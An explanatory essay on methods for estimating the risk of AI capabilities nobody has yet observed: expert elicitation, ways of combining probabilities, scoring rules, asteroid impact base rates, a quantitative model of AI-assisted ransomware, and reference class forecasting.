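# Judging the risks of AI capabilities that no one has yet observed

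## Why unseen capabilities are hard to put a number on

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding a flaw in software or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. Evaluators, who test AI systems for companies and governments, can measure the capabilities of models that already exist. But safeguards and rules often have to be decided before there is a model to test, so evaluators and policymakers also have to judge capabilities that nobody has observed and the harm that might follow from them. Forecasting, safety engineering and health economics offer methods for doing this, but their practitioners disagree about whether the judgement should be expressed as a probability.

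An evaluator may have to say how likely it is that next year's models will help someone start an epidemic, although no model has done so. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*,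 OpenAI's model o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

### Three questions in one

The epidemic forecast contains three questions that people often run together: whether the capability will appear, whether someone will then misuse it or it will go wrong, and how bad the result would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define AI risk as the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity. By that definition a capability is a source of risk and not itself the risk, and a model's score on a test answers only part of the first question. In its simplest form the calculation is a product:

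expected harm = P(capability appears) × P(harmful event, given the capability) × severity

Suppose an evaluator gives the capability a 50% chance of appearing, gives a harmful event a 2% chance if it does, and expects 100,000 deaths from such an event. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.02 × 100,000 gives 1,000 expected deaths. If the 2% should have been 0.2%, the answer falls to 100, however carefully the evaluator estimated the other two factors. If all three factors are too high by a factor of three, the product is 27 times too high. Three independent errors of that size would partly cancel and typically combine to a factor of about seven, but errors with a common cause do not cancel. A generally alarmed forecaster, for example, will tend to overestimate every factor. The problem grows with the number of factors. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that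 five factors have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten factors have 45. Most current risk models assume that the factors are independent.

The simple product also leaves out harm that would happen without the capability. If the experts' 0.3% is the risk without it and their 1.5% is the risk with it, someone who gave the capability a 10% chance of arriving in time would put the total risk at 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.42%. Someone who knew it had already arrived would say 1.5%, so a mistake about timing alone changes the answer more than threefold.

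Forecasting when a dangerous capability will appear requires several assumptions. One common plan is to watch for weaker "precursor" capabilities as a warning. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists what this plan requires: the precursors must be necessary for the dangerous capability, the tests must bring out what the model can do, and the gap in computing power between the two capabilities must be wide enough for someone to notice the precursor first. Researchers have no good general method for predicting which capabilities will appear before others.

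A survey can ask experts to assume a given pace of AI progress and estimate only the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did this with a standing panel in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The severity of the harm affects the estimates at least as much, so a probability of "AI harm" means little unless it specifies the severity. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 1% to 5% for the catastrophe by the same year.

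*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) multiplies six factors to estimate the risk of epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. It estimates that if future systems crossed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% ranges run from 146 to 35,000 deaths before the change and from 1,200 to 305,000 after it. The sevenfold increase can be more certain than either level, even though the top of each range is roughly 250 times the bottom. Part of that width comes from factors that are the same in both cases, such as the number of people an epidemic would kill, and these cancel out of the ratio. The increase is still a judgement, and the median estimates of the experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model implied a fourfold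 rise in deaths.

### What the number means

According to *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, the frequency interpretation defines the probability of an outcome as how often it occurs within a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases. For example, a fair die shows a two in about a sixth of a long run of throws. An insurer's probability for car accidents is also a frequency.

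The 0.3% above must be a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun the year 2028 to measure a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic definition, which comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. These prices must be consistent with each other. Suppose events A and B cannot both happen, and you price a bet on A at 0.10, a bet on B at 0.20, and a bet on "A or B" at only 0.25. A bookmaker can sell you the two separate bets for 0.30, buy the combined one from you for 0.25, and keep 0.05 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability.

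The argument constrains how a person's probabilities relate to one another but puts almost no limit on where they start. A forecaster at 0.1% and a forecaster at 25% can both be consistent. Real bets on catastrophe are also awkward, because a winner might not survive to collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Every published "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity, is a degree of belief, yet listeners hear it as a measured likelihood, as the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* complains.

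Risk analysts also separate uncertainty due to randomness, which they call aleatoric, from uncertainty due to ignorance, which they call epistemic. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. How the die will land is random, while your uncertainty about the three hidden faces is ignorance, which you could resolve by turning the die over. A sensible estimate of the probability of a star is 1/3, the share among the faces you have seen. The evidence guarantees a probability of only 1/6, since only one face certainly has a star, but the probability could be as high as 4/6, since all three hidden faces might have one. If someone gives a single number, you can't tell which of these three they mean.

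Lohn judges that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and Touzet and colleagues agree. They cite the lack of historical data, outsiders' limited access to the models, and the training process, which fits billions of internal values to data and so leaves nobody with a blueprint for predicting what a model will do. Unlike randomness, this ignorance can shrink when someone runs the right test.

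### Grading a forecast

We can check a forecaster's degrees of belief if the forecaster states enough of them. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events they put at 20% occurs. But a forecaster can be well calibrated just by giving every question the long-run average, which doesn't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. Scoring rules, formulas that grade a forecast once the outcome is known, also reward forecasters for making that distinction.

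Suppose two forecasters are asked whether some model will match the top virologists within a year. One says 20%, the other says 70%, and a model does it. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 20% forecast gets (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the 70% forecast gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecasts get −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and −ln 0.7 = 0.36. Lower is better for both scores, and under both, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p² from stating a probability p, which is smallest when p is 0.2.

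The Brier and log scoring rules diverge at extreme probabilities. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens takes a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite log penalty, which no later success can offset. Exaggerating a rare risk brings almost no penalty. If a forecaster gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event, which is ten thousand times too high, the Brier penalty is 0.0001 when the event doesn't happen.

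*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* builds a thought experiment on this weakness. One imaginary forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. For the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better, the two would need about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score. The essay concludes that no one can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks, which is too strong. Its figures compare overall records on two different sets of events, most of them not rare at all, and checking only the rare forecasts takes far fewer. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none happens, that is grounds for suspicion, because correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The obstacle to running this check is that nobody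 has 300 resolved questions that resemble an AI catastrophe.

### No record, and no obvious experts

One of the two basic difficulties in this subject is that there is no record of the event. Engineers who assess nuclear plants can list the ways a component might fail, assign each a probability and combine the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that this method fails for general-purpose AI because nobody can list its possible failures in advance.

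The other difficulty is identifying the few people who might know the answer. A title or a publication list shows that someone knows virology, but not that they can predict what a novice with a chatbot will manage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the result of a randomised trial of uplift, meaning how much access to an AI system raises a person's chance of success at a task. The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. One trial cannot settle whose forecasts deserve trust, but it gives a reason to doubt credentials as a guide. The lack of past events makes good forecasters harder to identify, because there are no past forecasts to grade. Jackson and colleagues note that experts also struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier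 data to calibrate on.

### Why asteroids are easier

People can sometimes estimate how likely an event is even if no one has observed it. Nobody in recorded history has seen a kilometre-wide asteroid strike the Earth, but astronomers can estimate roughly how often it happens. They start with smaller impacts that people have observed. Satellite records of fireballs suggest that an object about 10 metres across arrives roughly once a decade, give or take a factor of two, according to *NEOMOD 2* (2023). For larger objects, astronomers count them with telescopes, use statistical models to correct for the ones that surveys miss, and use orbital mechanics to calculate the chance that any one of them hits.

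In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) use a short calculation to estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth. They simulated five million asteroids for 150 years and found three impacts, or four in a billion per object per year. Multiplying that rate by an estimated 22,800 real objects larger than 140 metres gives about 9 in 100,000 a year, or one impact every 11,000 years. Because the count is so small, one impact more or fewer would have changed the annual figure to 12 or 6 in 100,000. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) puts the average interval at 19,000 to 24,000 years for objects larger than 140 metres and 570,000 to 660,000 years for those over a kilometre.

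These numbers are less consistent than their reputation suggests. Nugent and colleagues describe the estimates as roughly constant over 80 years, but the values they list range from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 2,000. For 10-metre objects, the model in *NEOMOD 3* gives one impact about every 40 years, while observed fireballs suggest one every ten. Astronomers can at least see this fourfold gap and look for its cause. For AI-caused extinction, one study that Lohn cites found a 250-fold gap between the estimates of a "sceptical" and a "concerned" group, and there are no comparable observations to show which is closer to the truth.

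Measurement can also quickly reduce uncertainty about a single asteroid. On 18 February 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA) put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 2.8%. New telescope observations halved that estimate the next day, and within days further observations had ruled out almost every orbit that led to an impact, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. Asteroid research is weakest on severity. There is almost no data to test models of the global damage from a very large impact, and the missing data would have to come from such an impact.

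*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* notes that another year without an AI catastrophe fits optimistic and pessimistic theories about equally well. Suppose one theory puts the annual risk at 0.1% and a rival puts it at 2%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 99% under the first and 82% under the second, so a person who began with even odds would end at about 55 to 45 in favor of the first. If the pessimists hold that the danger begins only once some capability exists, quiet years before that point are no evidence against them. The essay also argues that new evidence may push the two camps further apart. The uplift trial is a small counterexample. After forecasters saw its result and one another's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk moved noticeably closer together, though it is hard to say how much of that came from the result and how much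 from seeing the other estimates.

### Five answers

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to assess such risks but leave the method largely open, and analysts have taken five approaches. In structured expert elicitation, they collect probabilities from a panel under a fixed procedure and combine them. Base-rate forecasting starts from how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases and adjusts for differences in the current case. Early health technology assessment, which developed around medical products still in development, starts from the decision and works out what would have to be true for one choice to be better than another. Scenario planning works through several coherent accounts of the future, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure those accounts instead of debating precise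 probabilities. Other analysts, including Lohn, report two quantities instead of relying on a single probability. Belief measures how strong the evidence for a claim is, and Plausibility measures how much room the evidence against it leaves.

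## Asking a panel of experts for probabilities

Decisions about unobserved AI capabilities already depend on someone's judgement. When a company releases a model with certain safeguards, somebody there has decided that the remaining risk is small enough, whether or not they wrote down a number. People who favour structured expert elicitation want that judgement recorded, along with the exact questions, the spread of the answers and the reasons for them.

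Most leading AI companies use if-then rules, under which they add safeguards if a model reaches some capability threshold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that such rules measure only the source of the risk. They want estimates of the harm itself, partly because people can notice when a number turns out wrong. If a panel predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some kind of attack by ten, and losses then stay flat, the panel has to explain why. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is compatible with almost any result. Regulators can also compare a number with a limit. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

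Nuclear engineers turned to expert panels because serious reactor accidents are too rare for records to show how often they happen. For a 1990 study of five American plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had specialists estimate quantities that neither experiments nor operating records could supply, and it was still publishing advice on running such panels in 2016. Health agencies have a similar problem when they must decide whether a treatment is worth its cost before long-term patient data exist. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) wrote a standard procedure for these agencies, *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, with funding from the UK's Medical Research Council. These precedents only partly apply to AI, because reactor engineers ask experts to fill gaps in a model based largely on records of how pumps and valves behave,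 while an AI panel may have to supply nearly every important number.

### Delphi and IDEA

The older of the two main procedures is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. The organisers send every expert the same questionnaire, circulate the answers and reasons without names, and let everyone revise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for this. Anonymity reduces the influence of conformity and status. Some disagreements also disappear once experts discover that they had read a definition differently, leaving the substantive ones.

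IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that adds a discussion among the experts. Researchers have used it in environmental risk assessment and political science.

The organisers first choose the panel. Few people have all three kinds of expertise that Bojke and colleagues describe, which are substantive (knowing the subject), normative (being able to express that knowledge as probabilities) and adaptive (being able to extend it to a case nobody has encountered).

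A well-worded question asks for an observable quantity, one that someone could calculate from simple data if the data existed. "Of 100 attempts by a ten-person gang to break into companies of this size, how many would succeed?" is a better question than "How much more dangerous does AI make ransomware?" (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Two experts who answer the first question differently must disagree about what would happen.

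Each expert then investigates alone and writes four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. For the break-in question, someone might answer 10, 50 and 25, with 80% confidence. An analyst could treat 10 and 50 as the 10th and 90th percentiles of that person's belief. Other procedures ask everyone for a 90% range, and people tend to make such ranges too narrow. IDEA's designers argue that experts are less overconfident when they choose both the range and the confidence.

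The organisers show the panel everyone's answers, and a facilitator leads a discussion to find out whether the experts understood the question in the same way and whether any of them knows something that the others don't. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these final estimates. Privacy reduces the pressure to conform, although a persuasive speaker may already have influenced the others during the discussion.

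### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI-assisted attack next year at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 6.9%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. For the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability:

(0.0010 × 0.0050 × 0.0101 × 0.0309 × 0.4286)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0146, which is a probability of 1.4%

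So the same five answers can produce a headline figure of 1%, 1.4% or 6.9%, depending on the rule used to combine them. When one expert changes their mind, the effect on the result also depends on the rule.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 30% to 60% | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.9% | 12.9% | 6.9% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
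| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

One person accounts for 6 of the 6.9 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. If that person misread the question, most of the mean comes from a mistake. But if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the mean is the correct probability, and an official who cares about expected losses should use it. For an attack that would cost $1 billion, the mean implies an expected loss of $69 million and the median implies $10 million.

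Taking the median of the experts' probabilities protects the result against cranks and typing errors, but it also ignores a lone specialist who knows something alarming. The median is least reliable when a panel splits into camps. If three of five experts say 0.1% and two say 50%, the median is 0.1%, but it jumps to 50% if one of the three switches to the higher estimate.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have seen much the same evidence and differ mainly because of random error in how they weigh it. It also gives the same result whether the organisers combine the answers before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose all five experts learn something that multiplies the odds of an attack by four. The geometric mean gives 5.5% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 23% if the organisers combine the answers before the update and 16% if they combine them afterwards.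 The weakness of the geometric mean is that one overconfident expert with a very low answer can sharply lower the combined probability. A single answer of zero makes the combined answer zero, whatever the other four think.

An average can't be higher than the highest answer or lower than the lowest. But if each of the five experts has a separate piece of evidence that an attack is coming, the combined evidence may justify a higher probability than any of them gave. Organisers can also give more weight to experts who did well on test questions, but they still have to choose a rule for combining the weighted answers. They should choose it before they see the answers, because when the answers are spread this widely, the rule largely determines the result.

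### What the health-care protocol recommends

To write their protocol, Bojke and colleagues reviewed existing guidelines, searched the literature on topics such as selecting experts and combining answers, and ran three experiments. They then tried the protocol on a model of asthma diagnosis. The protocol recommends choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject, asking about observable quantities, and recording each expert's beliefs separately instead of asking the group to agree on an answer.

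The existing guidelines contradicted one another on many points, and the team found a lack of empirical evidence for the recommendations on almost every choice. They relied instead on principles, such as transparency and the need to capture each expert's own uncertainty, but in some cases even these were not enough to rule an option out. They found consistent support for three ways of reducing bias: giving experts feedback, getting them to consider more information and avoiding unnecessary anchors (numbers that pull later answers towards them). The evidence conflicted on whether it helps to warn or train experts about bias, and whether to meet in person or online. Panels have a long history in nuclear safety and medicine, which shows that they are practical but not that each step of the procedure makes the answers more accurate.

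The recommended methods are meant for national agencies that assess health technologies. Bojke and colleagues say that decisions about early technologies, and decisions made locally, need further thought. Access to experts may be limited, and a group may sometimes have to talk before it can produce a probability distribution. Anyone assessing a new AI capability is likely to have both problems. That is a reason to prefer IDEA, in which experts hold a discussion between two private estimates, over a purely individual survey, though the reason is supported more by plausibility than by trials.

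### From benchmark scores to dollars

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has produced the most detailed version of this approach for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's general method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the team used a language model to simulate experts.

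The ransomware model describes gangs of about ten people, with resources of around $1 million, who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a public-facing web application. They copy the company's data and then encrypt it. The team first estimated the yearly damage without AI, as a product of four factors:

10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

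An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of each step, including 65% for spreading through the company's network, 90% for collecting the data, and 80% for encrypting the files and blocking recovery. Most of the damage is the $650,000 cost of recovering. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay around $550,000. The team took these figures from incident reports, industry surveys and similar records, and had a cybersecurity expert review them.

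To add AI, the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked what value each factor would take if a gang had full access to an AI that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. "Reliably" meant more than nine times out of ten. The five answers give five points on a curve from test score to risk. The method's main attraction for judging unseen capabilities is that an analyst can use this curve to read off a value for a score that no model has yet reached.

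This method requires a lot of work from the experts. The team approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. It asked each of them for about 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of capability, with a range and a reason for every estimate, and then held a second round. The team skipped factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. Between the rounds, superforecasters led an online workshop.

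The experts' written reasons may be more useful than their probabilities. On whether AI would increase the number of ransomware gangs, some experts argued that the main barrier to starting out isn't technical. For example, LockBit, a ransomware group that recruits partners to carry out attacks, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware code. The reply was that victims need to recognise a gang's name before they take its threats seriously. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is excellent at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that these skills used to improve together, when models learned mostly from large bodies of text, but that newer training methods can improve coding without improving persuasion. Researchers could test this, and the result would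 narrow the estimates.

The team then turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities they used the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities with no upper limit, such as attempts or dollars, they used a relative of it called PERT, whose mean is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If an expert's fitted curve for attempts per gang runs from 100 to 900 and peaks at a best guess of 200, its mean is 300. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would ignore that difference, and such differences compound across the factors.

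The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them to get a yearly total. It repeats this thousands of times, and the totals form a distribution of possible harm. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time avoids mixing an optimist's answers with a pessimist's. Every expert has equal weight, so the result resembles an arithmetic mean and is just as sensitive to high answers. For the human panel, the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the results.

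The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. Even the lower, simulated estimates are very uncertain. They put the most likely damage at $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025 and $196 million with an AI that could solve the hardest of the chosen tasks. In the second case, the 5th and 95th percentiles were $30 million and $2.9 billion. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

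Some of the panel's answers support that caution. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's ought to be less sure and give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. These errors matter because the panel had only nine members.

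In a more encouraging test, the team gave one expert reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, having deliberately falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. But the test involved only one person, and it used numbers that incident data can help to check. Nobody can run the same test on the estimates of AI's effect, because the right answers are unknown.

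### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues covered a much wider range of risks in much less detail. Between September and November 2025 they asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 categories of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. For each category in which they claimed expertise, the experts assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it makes "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy.

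Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Their highest average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts, both estimates fell to about 12%, and the estimate for competition between developers fell further, from 16.6% to about 7%. Five categories stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, and judged users and the public most vulnerable to them.

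These probabilities are strikingly high, partly because the definition of catastrophe includes both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, which are equally bad only if a life is worth $100,000. An expert worried about an enormous wave of fraud and one worried about a pandemic can both answer 15%. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot tests, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

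The choice of experts probably raised the numbers too. Some people nominated themselves, and of the 826 invited through channels the team could track, only 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI have more reason to spend three rounds answering questions about it. Each expert also rated the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues raise both points, and add that their experts are specialists without a record of accurate forecasting. They also report averages, although the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. When answers vary that much, a few high ones can lift the mean well above the median.

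The paper describes its percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and treats 10% as a reference level that a category could cross if the definitions changed slightly. These caveats are easily lost, as they are in a heading on the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which states that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The text below the heading does attribute the figure to the experts.

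### Framing, correlation and false precision

The way organisers ask a question can matter more than whom they ask. In survey research by the Forecasting Research Institute, people's estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format of the question, which is about the gap between 5% and one in 20 million. People whose answers vary that much with the format cannot have had a settled probability in mind beforehand.

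This is a serious objection to surveys about extinction, where the true answer could be almost anywhere near zero. It is weaker for questions such as how often a gang that has broken into one computer can spread to the rest of the network. If the true answer is around 65%, no wording can make an expert overestimate it by more than a factor of about 1.5, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Splitting a harm into steps produces questions whose answers fall in a range people have some feel for. Framing still has an effect there. Murray and colleagues warn, for example, that reviewers who see a finished baseline may stay close to it. Framing can also change a ranking. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI came 20th for severity but 8th when the experts picked their three greatest concerns. Organisers can at least ask the same question in two formats and publish both results.

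A second objection is that these models treat related things as independent. This is only partly fair for the steps of an attack, because Murray and colleagues ask for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did, and those probabilities can be multiplied. The problem is with larger factors, such as the number of gangs and their success rate. If AI makes attacks easier, more gangs will probably try, but the model leaves out this link. Suppose there is an even chance that AI helps a lot, giving 40 gangs a 20% success rate, or helps little, giving 10 gangs a 6% rate. Multiplying the average number of gangs by the average success rate gives 25 × 0.13 = 3.25, which is about a quarter below the true average of the two products, (8 + 0.6) / 2 = 4.3.

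Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high. If an attacker has two routes into a network and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51% if they are independent. If the same defence blocks both, the chance may be no more than 30%. The same problem arises when readers combine the results of the 272-expert study. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because they never asked for a joint probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Their categories also overlap, so an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

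Critics also complain of false precision. For the $102 million baseline, for example, the team consulted published averages for a ransom payment that ran from $106,000 to $3.9 million, partly because they covered different years and companies of different sizes. Giving a range, the usual reply, solves only part of the problem, because the ranges in these models reflect the experts' doubts about the numbers they were asked for but not doubts about the model itself. The ransomware model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond with better tools, and both assumptions could make its estimates too high. The experts also gave ranges for an average year rather than the worst one, so Murray and colleagues think the method probably underestimates risks in which rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. They recommend modelling those losses separately,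 and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

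## Starting from the record of similar cases

The ransomware panel worked through an attack step by step and estimated how AI would change each one. Forecasters call this the inside view because it is based on the details of the case at hand. Psychologists have found that people who rely on it are usually too confident. Base-rate forecasters take the outside view. They start from the record of similar cases and depart from it only as far as the evidence about the new case justifies.

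### Why details mislead

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write an Israeli school textbook on decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the work would take. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the expert couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. The expert had already known this when estimating about two years for their own team. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and nobody used the book.

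Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast "surely a fluke". He claims only that past cases give a rough idea of the answer, and here they showed that an estimate of two years was far too low.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explain in *Intuitive Prediction* how careful planners make this mistake. Builders finish on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are twenty independent problems, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 64%. Planners who consider the problems one at a time see only small risks, so they can miss how likely a delay is. They don't need the list if they look up how long similar buildings took, because those times already reflect everything that went wrong, including problems nobody would have thought to list. This is the best argument for applying the outside view to AI,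 where nobody can list the possible failures in advance.

People also have a strong tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the truth typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. People did worse when they knew less. The true distance fell outside their ranges 15% of the time for London to Tel Aviv and 28% of the time for New Delhi to Peking, although the two distances are about equal. Weather forecasters, who see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the next day whether they were right, were an exception. Anyone judging an unseen AI capability will get less feedback than they do.

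Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction that keeps some of the expert's intuition. Suppose a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while similar novels sell 4,000 on average. The publisher estimates how often they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts, and answers 80%. Doubling that and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough measure of how well their hunches predict sales. The corrected forecast moves that fraction of the way from the average to the hunch:

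4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

A publisher who picked the better seller only half the time would have to forecast 4,000 for every novel. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had systematically tested the procedure. They also accepted that it would almost never predict an exceptional result, because trying to catch the exceptions produces many false alarms. That tradeoff is sensible for book sales but worse for catastrophes, where one miss can do more harm than many false alarms.

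Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, applied the idea to decisions in organisations. They argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. Asking people about those statistics can partly correct this. In one experiment, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, which both groups already knew, and that group's expectations were 20% lower.

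### Adjusting the cost of a tram line

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which British officials now use. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that rail projects cost on average 45% more than forecast, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg attributes the errors to optimism and to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding, since errors caused by poor data would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved.

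Flyvbjerg's procedure lets a planner budget for overruns without predicting what will go wrong. The planner first chooses a class of completed projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. For rail, Flyvbjerg had 46 projects. The planner then works out the distribution of overruns in that class, for example how many projects went over by less than 10% or less than 50%. Finally, the planner decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and reads off how much to add to the budget. For rail, a planner who accepts a 50% risk adds 40%, one who accepts a 20% risk adds 57%, and one who accepts a 10% risk adds 68%.

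Engineering consultants first used these figures in October 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and had added £64 million for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants multiplied the base estimate by 1.57 and got £400 million. The promoters would have needed £357 million for even a 50% chance of staying within budget.

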